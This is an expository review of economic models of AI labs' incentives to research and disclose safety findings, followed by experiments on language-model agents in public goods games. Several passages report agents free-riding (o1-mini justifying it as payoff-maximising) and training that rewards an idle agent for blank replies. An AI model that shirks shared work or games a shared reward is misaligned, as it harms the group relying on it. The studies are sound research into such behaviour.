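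The advice about small groups also depends on each group suffering only from its own failure. That may be true when a lab's careless work ruins its own project. But if one lab's unsafe model harms everyone, the relevant group is the whole industry, and dividing it into small groups of signatories doesn't make anyone's choice more likely to decide the outcome.

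## Why an AI company produces or withholds safety findings

A company that suspects a failure in its AI models must decide whether to study the failure and whether to tell anyone what it finds. In most of the theoretical models discussed so far, others see a result as soon as it exists. But AI companies can keep their results secret, and a reason to do the research can also be a reason not to publish it.

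### Two decisions

Suppose a safety finding costs 10 to produce. It is worth 8 to the company that produces it and 5 to each of four rivals if they can use it. The total value is 28, so the five companies would gain 18 between them. But the company that produced it would lose 2, so none of them would produce it.

Suppose one company is larger and the finding is worth 12 to it, perhaps because it has more customers to protect. It gains 2 even if it produces the finding alone. If it publishes, each rival gains 5 without contributing. This free-riding is harmless, as it was with the single diagnosis earlier.

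Once the company has the finding, it can't recover the 10 it spent, so its decision to publish depends only on the effects of disclosure. Suppose the company would lose 3 by publishing, because its rivals' products would become as safe as its own or because customers would learn how its model had failed. The company then keeps the finding secret, and the group gains 2 instead of the 19 it could have gained.

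Forcing companies to disclose safety findings solves the problem of withholding only if they still do the research. A company that expects to gain 12 from the research, spend 10 on it and lose 3 by publishing would end up with 12 − 10 − 3 = −1, so it would not start.

| Value to the producer | Loss from disclosure | If secrecy is allowed | If disclosure is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | No study | No study |
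| 12 | 1 | Study, kept secret | Study, published |
| 12 | 3 | Study, kept secret | No study |

Compulsory disclosure should therefore work best for things a company learns without deciding to look for them, such as accidents involving its own products.

Rivals could also pay for the finding. They would gain 20 from it, which is more than the larger company's loss of 3 or the 5 that a company valuing the finding at 8 would need. But each rival would prefer the others to pay, and none can judge the finding before seeing it.

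Sometimes a company gains by making its rivals safer. If an accident at one company would damage the whole industry, each rival's use of the remedy might be worth 1 to the producer, and publishing would then bring in 4 and lose 3. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses nuclear power as a precedent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of uninvolved companies. Trout's conclusion is more pessimistic, because a shared reputation also lets careless companies free-ride on others' care.

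### Which findings companies underproduce

Customers, liability law and regulation give companies in most industries reasons to make their products safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that all three may be too weak for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex system is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. Safety work also takes time, which a company may not want to spend if being first is valuable. Being second has advantages too, such as free-riding on the front-runner's research. If those advantages are large, companies have less reason to rush but also less reason to do the research first.

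A company's incentive to do safety research depends heavily on the kind of accident the research would prevent. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, separates ordinary product failures from catastrophes. A chatbot that invents a refund policy annoys the business that deployed it, so a developer that solved the problem would win customers. Preventing a rare disaster wins few customers, because they may never see any difference. The research needed may also be exploratory, expensive at the start, and easy for others to use. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of work on everyday reliability, but expects companies to do too little research on preventing catastrophes.

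As evidence, he cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's disbanding of the team working on the control of future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted more priority for safety research. Fewer of them answered "much more" when the question's examples included everyday harms such as biased decisions. This evidence is consistent with underinvestment in preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't show that spillovers are the cause. A company racing to release a model would rush its tests even if rivals could never use the results.

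Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, ideally through one insurer that the AI companies own jointly. Such an insurer could fund research on behalf of all of them. In the example above, it would compare the cost of 10 with the full 28 instead of 8. He concedes that an insurer wouldn't fund new ways of building AI unrelated to the products it already covers.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) looks at ordinary accidents in more detail. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents cost the businesses money but don't directly cost the provider anything.

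The businesses tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its competitors, but those sales only move from one agency to another. Suppose five businesses sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the accident rate. By Tsoy's formulas, each business wants about 53% more safety data than would be best for industry profit. That is still about 3% less than the best amount when consumers' gains from the products are also counted, and this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

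The provider may invest too little, because it pays for its own safety work but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose it charges a subscription, has half the bargaining power, and must quadruple its data to double the data's usefulness to the businesses. If the businesses also collect their own data, the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately.

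Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes and gives the provider no competitors, so the provider's underinvestment can't result from rival AI companies copying its work. Together with Trout's argument, this suggests that companies that suffer from accidents may invest heavily in preventing them, while AI developers have the weakest reasons to study failures that are rare or mostly harm others.

### Why competitors might share

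Work in the philosophy of science suggests that competitors can have good reasons to publish. In 2017, Michael Strevens asked why scientists who all want to be first would agree to share everything. He considered the chance that one group beats another when both would eventually succeed. That chance stays the same if sharing makes each group more likely to succeed, lets both succeed earlier by the same amount of time, or speeds both up by the same factor. The groups can therefore all benefit from sharing without changing who is likely to win.

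For example, suppose company A would take two years on average to make a discovery and company B four, with discoveries arriving at random as in the exponential bandit. A wins two thirds of the time. If sharing findings makes both twice as fast, A still wins two thirds of the time. But if B learns more than A and both now take one year, A wins only half the time, so it has a reason to refuse to share. Strevens's argument also concerns an agreement that all the groups sign. Each group would do even better by receiving findings without sharing its own, so the agreement needs enforcement, such as the threat of losing future exchanges.

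Remco Heesen studied scientists who decide for themselves whether to publish each stage of a project. A scientist who completes one stage can publish it for credit or keep it quiet to get a head start on the next. Heesen showed that scientists have a reason to publish each stage immediately if credit is proportional to difficulty, or if early stages earn more credit relative to their difficulty than later ones.

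Suppose two equally fast scientists are racing to finish two equally hard stages of research, and the first to finish stage one expects her rival to publish as soon as possible. If she publishes, she gets the credit for stage one and has a 50% chance of winning stage two. If she keeps quiet, she has a 50% chance of finishing stage two before her rival finishes stage one, in which case she gets all the credit. Otherwise, she loses the credit for stage one and has a 50% chance of winning stage two. If each stage earns half the credit, she gets an average of 75% of the total by publishing and 62.5% by keeping quiet. If the last stage earns 90%, she gets an average of 55% by publishing and 72.5% by keeping quiet.

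AI development probably looks more like the second case, because most of the profit comes from the last steps before a company can sell a product. Heesen's theorem therefore gives companies little reason to publish capability findings (results that make AI systems more powerful). Strevens's argument also fails for capability findings when the laggard would learn more than the leader. It works better for safety findings, because companies that care at least a little about safety could all gain by agreeing to share remedies that don't change who is likely to win.

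### When safety findings have other uses

Many safety findings affect the race, contrary to what that argument assumes. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and a better product. Trout welcomes this overlap because it gives companies a reason to do safety research, but it also gives them a reason to withhold the results. Companies may therefore produce many findings about everyday reliability but publish few of them. They could publish findings about rare disasters without giving up a competitive advantage, but they have little reason to produce them.

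The dual-use objection is that publication can also help people who want to cause harm. Suppose the finding in the earlier example is a new way to make AI models assist with cyberattacks. Publishing it still brings the four rivals 20, but if attackers use it to cause 25 worth of damage, keeping it secret is better than publishing it. Telling only the four rivals avoids the damage as long as none of them leaks the finding. The objection is therefore stronger against publishing a finding than against sharing it privately.

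Simple methods are the easiest to share privately. For example, the United States shared basic nuclear safety and security methods with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963. Sharing more complex methods takes trust, because scientists have to pass on practical know-how without revealing secrets.

Askell and colleagues say five factors make cooperation on responsible AI development more likely: trust, a large shared gain when everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small advantage from not returning others' cooperation, and a large shared loss when nobody cooperates. Suppose two companies each have a finding worth 5 to the other, and each loses 3 by disclosing its own. If both disclose, each gains 2. If only one discloses, it loses 3 and the other gains 5, which is 3 more than the other would have gained by also disclosing.

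In a single exchange, a company does better by 3 if it withholds, whatever the other does, so even complete trust wouldn't help. The most useful change would be to reduce what a company loses by disclosing, since this lowers both the loss from sharing alone and the gain from withholding while the other shares. If the exchange repeats, the loss that both companies suffer under mutual secrecy matters too. Under the earlier condition for repeated cooperation, the companies need a discount factor of at least 0.60. If mutual secrecy also led to accidents that lowered each company's payoff by 1 per round, 0.50 would be enough.

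### Sharing to keep a rival out of the race

A leader may also share its discoveries so that a laggard doesn't race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. They model two states, but companies could face similar incentives.

In each period, a state can pay to search for the next advance in AI. Every advance is useful immediately, and any of them might be the transformative one that ends the race. The winner then benefits and the loser is worse off. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

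Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes an advance, it gives the laggard an older one, so the distance between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both race from then on. The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets new technology without having to search for it. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives designs that the leader has already tested.

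The leader and the laggard both accept the bargain only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it must be two advances. A laggard that is one advance behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. A leader that is three or more ahead would rather keep its discoveries, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. When the immediate benefits of AI are smaller, a large gap can prevent a race, sometimes because the laggard gives up.

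Paying the laggard would not work as well as sharing technology with it. The laggard could take a lump sum and race anyway. If the payments were regular, the leader would stop them once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would expect this from the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager found that the deal can survive even when neither side can perfectly monitor the other.

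Free-riding helps the group here, since the leader shares its findings so that the laggard won't search. However, these are capability findings, which can create risks of their own. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard with limited capability doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so sharing that closed the gap could lead the laggard to use it. An agreement between companies that one of them will stop its research could also raise problems under competition law.

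### What rivals learn about each other

A safety report can reveal how capable a company's newest model is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that such information can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

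Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety level by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it already wins half the time, and each of those wins would now carry a 1% risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so it has no reason to cut safety.

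If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks to make up for its weakness. With the same numbers, a team's safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25. If all capabilities are public, safety depends on how close the teams are in capability. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without losing its lead, which gives it an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

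The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but it is hard to achieve because companies can test their own models. In practice, the choice is usually whether rivals learn the results. At an enmity of 1, public knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge. When enmity is low and cutting safety matters more than skill (a small *μ*), public knowledge is safer, as in the third row. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

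Their result depends on assuming that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) vary how much a small lead matters. Rivals may cut safety if they learn that they are close, but may compete less if they learn that they are far apart. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reports that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are decisive. Otherwise, public knowledge makes the players better off.

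AI companies compete for customers who can switch to another model, which suggests that small leads are often not decisive. A company that believes the next breakthrough will settle the race may disagree, but it could still share many safety fixes without revealing how its newest model performed.

Making defeat less bad for the loser also helps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model by having teams pledge that the winner will donate part of its profits. If both teams in the second row of the table pledge half and consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster, the paper's formulas show effective enmity falling from 1 to 0.625 and the probability of disaster with public capabilities falling from 42% to 28%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40 despite the donation.

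### Better safety research and faster races

Sharing safety findings could also change how fast companies choose to develop AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies in the period after AI automates machine-learning engineering and before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, while 5% always goes to safety research. Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes all later stages less dangerous. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

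In Gan's model, companies that race spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would set the share at 0.06%, lengthening the period to 69 months and reducing the risk to 6%. The racing figures are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the 50% share, then set the value of a lead so that companies would choose that share. The model adds an account of how the companies respond when something changes.

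The response depends on how much a month of delay reduces risk. Gan measures risk by cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers *H* by at least 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under the common rule. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and the rest arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

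If safety research becomes more productive, less danger remains for an extra month to remove. Delay is then worth less, and the companies speed up:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies stay at 50% | Share they choose for capability research | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 × baseline | 86% | 95% (the maximum) | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 × baseline | 63% | 61% | 66% |
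| 1.5 × baseline | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 × baseline | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% |

A 25% improvement would lower the risk by 12 percentage points if the companies kept the same speed, but they go faster, so the risk falls by only 9 points. Across the three improvements in the table, the added speed cancels between 26% and 34% of the risk reduction they would otherwise bring.

The first row shows that this offset doesn't always occur. When safety research is much less productive than the baseline, waiting adds so little safety that the companies race at full speed. Raising productivity to the baseline slows them down, and the risk falls by 14 points, compared with 8 if they had stayed at 95%. Whether better safety research speeds up the race therefore depends on how productive that research was to begin with.

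Gan doesn't model the sharing of safety findings. But if sharing makes every company's safety research more productive, his results are a reason to share, because risk falls in every case he calculates, even after the companies adjust. Sharing probably can't replace a limit on speed, because even doubling productivity leaves the risk at 44%, compared with 6% under the common rule with no improvement in productivity.

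These figures depend heavily on the scenario. Gan calculated the offset only for a starting risk of 75%. When he started from 25%, a racing company accepted a month of delay for a reduction in *H* of 0.017, about a fifth of the earlier figure. The model also fixes the share of computing power for safety, so it can't show whether companies would cut their own safety research when they can use other companies' research. If they did, sharing would reduce risk by less.

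Gan's result for capability findings reverses the usual advice to share safety research and keep capability research secret. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so going faster would no longer help a company win the prize. Each company's research would also move all of them forward together, so each would take the full added hazard into account. They would then slow down to the pace of the common rule. This works only if every company publishes everything immediately. A company that published late or kept some research private would regain a lead, and foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could use the findings too.

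## Experiments on whether language-model agents contribute to a group

In a single round of the six-player public goods game, self-interested players give nothing, but people and language-model agents usually give something. The amount agents give varies widely between models and can change with the language of the instructions, so a contribution doesn't by itself show that an agent has weighed the payoffs.

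In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), three copies of a model played a ten-round game. In each round, an agent either put 10 units into a pot or kept them. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split it equally among the three agents, so an agent that gave 10 units got back only 3.67, 6.67 or 9.67 from its own contribution. The agents also knew which round was the last, so in theory they should have kept their units in every round. Yet they contributed in roughly 40% to 60% of cases at first, and less often as the game went on. They contributed more often when the multiplier was higher.

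How often agents contributed depended heavily on their instructions. When prompted to be selfish, Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2% of the time, Mistral Large about 1% and GPT-4o never. When prompted to be cooperative, GPT-4o contributed much more often in the English version of the game than in the Vietnamese one. Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both languages. These averages come from only six to ten runs per condition.

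### Reasoning models and sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to play with sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of each round, each agent joined one of two groups. In the group with sanctions, members got 20 more tokens after the contribution stage and could spend a token to raise another member's payoff by 1 or lower it by 3. With all seven agents in that group and no fines, each would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if everyone contributed nothing.

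| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |

Human players in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design gave 18.3. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models worse at cooperating, and o1-mini's output did justify its free-riding as maximising its own payoff.

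The table only partly supports that conclusion. The average contribution of o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, and at medium effort it never free-rode. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from other features of how OpenAI trained them. More capable models tested since then haven't all behaved the same way either. In Malenfant's game, GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private payoff exactly, while Fable 5 nearly always gave up some of its own payoff to help.

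The agents also used sanctions differently from people. The human players handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model handed out more than 0.88. GPT-4o didn't punish at all, but none of its copies free-rode, so testing whether it would tolerate free-riders would require putting one in the group. The o3-mini agents at high effort punished one another most, relative to rewards, and averaged 37 tokens a round, less than they would have earned by giving nothing and punishing nobody.

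### Whether agents respond to risk

To tell whether an agent contributes out of habit, an experiment has to change the situation so that contributing no longer makes sense. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) did this in 3,950 games with five models. In each game, six players started with 40 units apiece and contributed 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120 units, the players kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all lost everything with probability *p*.

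If every member pays an equal share of the target, which is 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of 40 × (1 − *p*), which is 36 at a risk of 10% and 4 at a risk of 90%. The group should therefore pay nothing when the risk is below 50% and exactly 120 when it is above. Human players in the original experiment partly followed this pattern, with groups reaching the target in half of the games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

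Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, where a contribution does nothing but reduce the contributor's payoff. The original prompt never said what the player should want, and it told the group that it "must" reach the target. In another version, Huynh and colleagues used neutral language and said that only the player's own cash mattered:

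| Model | Original prompt, no risk | Own cash matters, no risk | Own cash matters, 10% risk | Own cash matters, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

(The figures are average contributions per player, out of 40.)

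Neutral language alone made little difference for most models. With a stated goal, Claude and Gemini stopped paying when there was no risk, so the original contributions were probably an attempt to follow what seemed to be the prompt's instructions. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then moved from a small contribution at low risk to the equal share at high risk. A very cautious player might pay 20 even to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, so Claude's and Gemini's steady contributions aren't necessarily a mistake.

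Caution can't explain all of the models' choices, however. When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy had the higher average payoff, and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they still contributed the same amounts in the game. Grok and Qwen kept contributing in some games after the pool had reached the target or could no longer reach it. The prompt didn't show the running total, so some of those contributions may have been arithmetic errors.

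### Whether agents respond to one another

The models' contributions depended more on their partners than on the risk. Huynh and colleagues put one model in a group with five simple programs that always gave 0, 2 or 4. For every model except Grok, the type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in the model's total contribution, while the risk and its interaction with partner type accounted for at most 5%. If the models had always made the best response, risk would have accounted for half of the variation.

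The models often responded poorly to their partners' behavior. The best total contribution is zero both when partners never contribute, because the model can't reach the target alone, and when partners always give 4, because the group reaches the target without its help. With partners who gave nothing, Qwen contributed an average of 30 units. With partners who always gave 4, Grok contributed 33, while GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 4.5, a reasonable amount to give before learning how they play. No model gave zero throughout a game in which zero was the best response.

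Models did free-ride when they were grouped with other models. Grok gave far more than its share, and most other models gave less when more of their partners were Grok agents. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 10.5 units instead of its usual 20 when it played with five Grok agents. This free-riding rarely harmed the group, since groups that included Grok agents reached the target in the great majority of games.

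Qwen held back much less but caused more damage. It usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When the pool was one round of equal shares short of the target, Qwen skipped the last contribution 92% of the time, and Gemini 0.1% of the time. Suppose five Gemini agents contribute 20 units each and one Qwen agent contributes 18, leaving the pool at 118, 2 units short of the target. If the risk is 90%, Qwen has kept 2 extra units but reduced its own expected payoff from 20 to 2.2 and everyone else's from 20 to 2. Groups with this mix reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while all-Gemini groups always reached it.

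Qwen skipped the last payment about as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it would be misleading to call this calculated free-riding. A group that needs every member's exact share to reach its target fails if one member stops early, whatever the reason. Groups of Claude or Grok agents usually reached the target even with a Qwen agent among them, because the other agents paid more than they had to.

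### Hundreds of agents

Running a language model for every choice in a large group is expensive, so in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy and then write it as a short program. Half of the prompts asked for strategies that served the group, using words such as "altruistic", and the other half asked for selfish ones. The programs then played 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256, given only the number of members who had cooperated in the previous round.

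In the public goods game, each player had 1 unit per round to give or keep, and contributions were multiplied by 2. Claude's and GPT's groups did badly once fewer than about 40% of the strategies were group-minded, because many group-minded strategies gave only if enough others did. Gemini's group-minded strategies were the least cooperative of the three, but its selfish strategies contributed more than the other models' in every round except the last, so even groups made up entirely of them did fairly well. How a model behaves when a user asks it to be selfish can therefore matter as much to the group as how it behaves when asked to be helpful.

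Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to switch to the model and the type of instruction that had earned others more. They measured the result on a scale from 0% for the worst possible outcome to 100% for the best:

| Game | Outcome in groups of 4 | Outcome in groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
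| Collective risk (half must contribute) | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups do better partly because some of them, by chance, contain only group-minded users, who then do well enough for others to copy them. If 40% of users are group-minded, about 1 in 39 groups of four will contain only such users, but a group of 64 almost never will.

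In the public goods game, though, players in the larger group also have a much stronger incentive to free-ride. With a multiplier of 2, a player gets back half of each unit it gives in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. Keeping the private return at one half would have required a multiplier of 32. The fall from 65% to 4% therefore combines the effect of group size with the effect of a lower private return. A return that shrinks as the group grows is realistic if a fixed benefit is divided among more users, but not for a safety finding, which is worth as much to each company however many use it.

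The simulation also assumes that users care only about payoffs and can see what others earn. Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation with their five models and found that the outcome also depends on which agents are compared with one another. Within any one group, the member that gives least earns most, so Qwen did best when only the six members of one group could copy one another. At a risk of 90%, the groups that selection favoured in this setup reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. When 30 agents mixed in changing groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

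### What happens when agents see more

In earlier models, letting members watch one another makes it possible to punish free-riders, but it can also encourage members to leave the work to others. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested the effect of visibility on ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download. The agents played six games of 20 rounds each.

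Every agent saw its own history and a summary of the group's last result, such as the total in the pot. The experimenters then added links that each let one agent see another's past choices but never its payoffs. They varied the number of links from 0 to 90, and with 90 every agent could see all nine others. Unlike the links in Bramoullé and Kranton's networks, these didn't affect who benefited from whose work. The full study had 1,080 runs, with 12 for each condition.

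| Game | What an agent chooses | Group score, no links | Group score, 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | A safe 10, or an unknown option that costs 8 to try and yields 24 | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Sum guessing | A number, so that all ten add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag hunt | A certain 12, or 20 if all ten choose the same | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | How many of 20 tokens to give, with a multiplier of 5 | 9,299 | 5,514 |
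| Threshold public goods | How many of 20 tokens to give to a project that pays once it has 800 | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Crowded bar | Home for 1, or a bar that pays 10, but −2 if seven or more go | 192 | 125 |

Each round counted for 5% less than the one before. Scores tended to rise with the number of links in the first two games and fall in the last three. The trend in the stag hunt was too weak to distinguish from chance.

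The effect in the public goods game is large. The group would score about 2,570 if every agent kept all its tokens and about 12,830 if every agent gave them all. The scores in the table therefore imply that agents gave roughly 66% of their tokens when they couldn't see one another and 29% when they could, with early rounds counting slightly more. In theory, they had little reason to give less. By the earlier formula for a grim trigger, a discount factor of 0.11 would be enough to sustain giving in this game, and every agent could already tell from the pot total when someone had held back.

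In the logs for five of the games, agents' choices moved towards the previous choices of the peers they could see. In the bar game, they moved away from them. Low contributions could therefore spread from one agent to the next. Ilami and Heydari describe this as contagion, which helps or hurts the group depending on whether the popular choice is good for it. An agent that sees others giving little might also cut its own contribution to avoid being exploited. That response is hard to distinguish from imitation in the logs, since both produce the same movement.

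The bandit game is the closest of the six to research, but it is a weak test of free-riding. Once someone has tried the unknown option, its value is known, and every agent has a private reason to use it because it yields 24 − 8 = 16, compared with 10 for the safe option. Waiting can therefore benefit an agent only until someone makes the first trial. Even without links, all agents could also see in the summary the best reward that anyone had found. The links only let them see others choosing the new option, and this was enough to move the group from about 70% to 97% of the possible improvement over always playing safe.

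Ilami and Heydari then kept the number of links at 40 and changed their arrangement. In the three games where visibility hurt, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, which scored 13% to 33% below the best. In the other games, the arrangement made little difference. In evolutionary models, such clusters often protect cooperators, because successful cooperators spread within them. But in these experiments, successful agents didn't replace unsuccessful ones, so a cluster could settle into low contributions.

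The general rule is less secure than the individual results. It rests on six games played by one small model, which played some of them badly. In the bar game with all links, for example, the group scored slightly less than the 128 it would have had if everyone had always stayed at home. Classifying the games also involves some judgement. The threshold game combines free-riding with coordination, and its score fell, recovered and fell again as links were added. The difference between the two sets of games has a *p*-value of 0.05, the lowest possible when comparing three games with three. Without the threshold game, the lowest possible value would be 0.10.

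### Familiar games without stakes

All five studies used either older models or cheap ones suited to running in large numbers, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The games are also a problem, because public goods games have appeared in textbooks for decades. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues classified the agents' explanations and found that appeals to the Nash equilibrium were 32 percentage points more common in increasingly uncooperative groups than in cooperative ones. A model may recognise the game and repeat the textbook answer or what people did in published experiments. Hiding the game's name doesn't prevent this if its structure is familiar.

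The payoffs are also only numbers in a prompt. An agent can't spend its game tokens, and it saves no computation by writing "0" instead of "20", as a research agent would by free-riding. The experiments therefore measure how a model interprets a described conflict of interest. This is relevant when users give agents such descriptions, but it is only indirect evidence about how agents behave when contributing takes work.

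### Lazy agents

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards change the model. If an agent does nothing and still gets a reward, training makes it more likely to do nothing next time. This may explain the idle agents in the pairs Zhang and colleagues studied, in which one agent plans and the other works through the problem.

One study used *ReMA* (2025), a system that rewards both a planner and a second agent when the final answer is correct. If the planner solves a problem alone and the second agent returns a blank, the training method gives every turn in the conversation the same credit. It therefore reinforces the blank as well as the solution, even if neither agent is trying to save effort.

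Dividing by the number of turns adds to the problem. Each turn gets half of the weight in a correct two-turn conversation but only a sixth in a six-turn one, so training reinforces each turn of the short conversation three times as strongly. Zhang and colleagues say that training also penalises short conversations less when they fail, but their formula implies the opposite, because it magnifies the penalty in the same way as the reward. The bias towards short conversations should therefore be clearest when the pair usually succeeds.

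The researchers measured idleness by hiding one agent's message from the model and checking how much the model's prediction of the next message changed. A message contributed nothing if hiding it left the prediction unchanged. As training went on, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Telling the second agent not to give trivial replies raised accuracy on the mathematics test from 74.4% to 75.6%, but that agent's influence stayed lower than before training.

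The full remedy removed the division, rewarded messages for their influence and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. Across seven sets of mathematics problems, these were the average scores:

| Arrangement | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without training | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Pair with the original training | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Single agent with training | 55.1% | 58.1% |
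| Pair with the remedy | 58.4% | 62.5% |

The original training thus improved the pairs on average, but they still scored lower than a single trained agent. Correcting the division alone wasn't enough. On one set of olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.3% with the full remedy, 47.9% with the division left in, and 45.3% without the reward for influence. The equal credit for every turn therefore seems to matter at least as much as the division. Some of the other differences amount to only a few answers. For example, 20.0% against 13.3% on a test of 30 problems is a difference of two answers.

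Rewarding influence gives each agent a reward for its own contribution, much as a finder's share does. But it also gives agents a new way to earn rewards without helping, because a confident mistake can change the next message as much as a useful step can. The remedy therefore also keeps the shared reward for a correct answer.

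## Experiments in which agents choose between searching and copying

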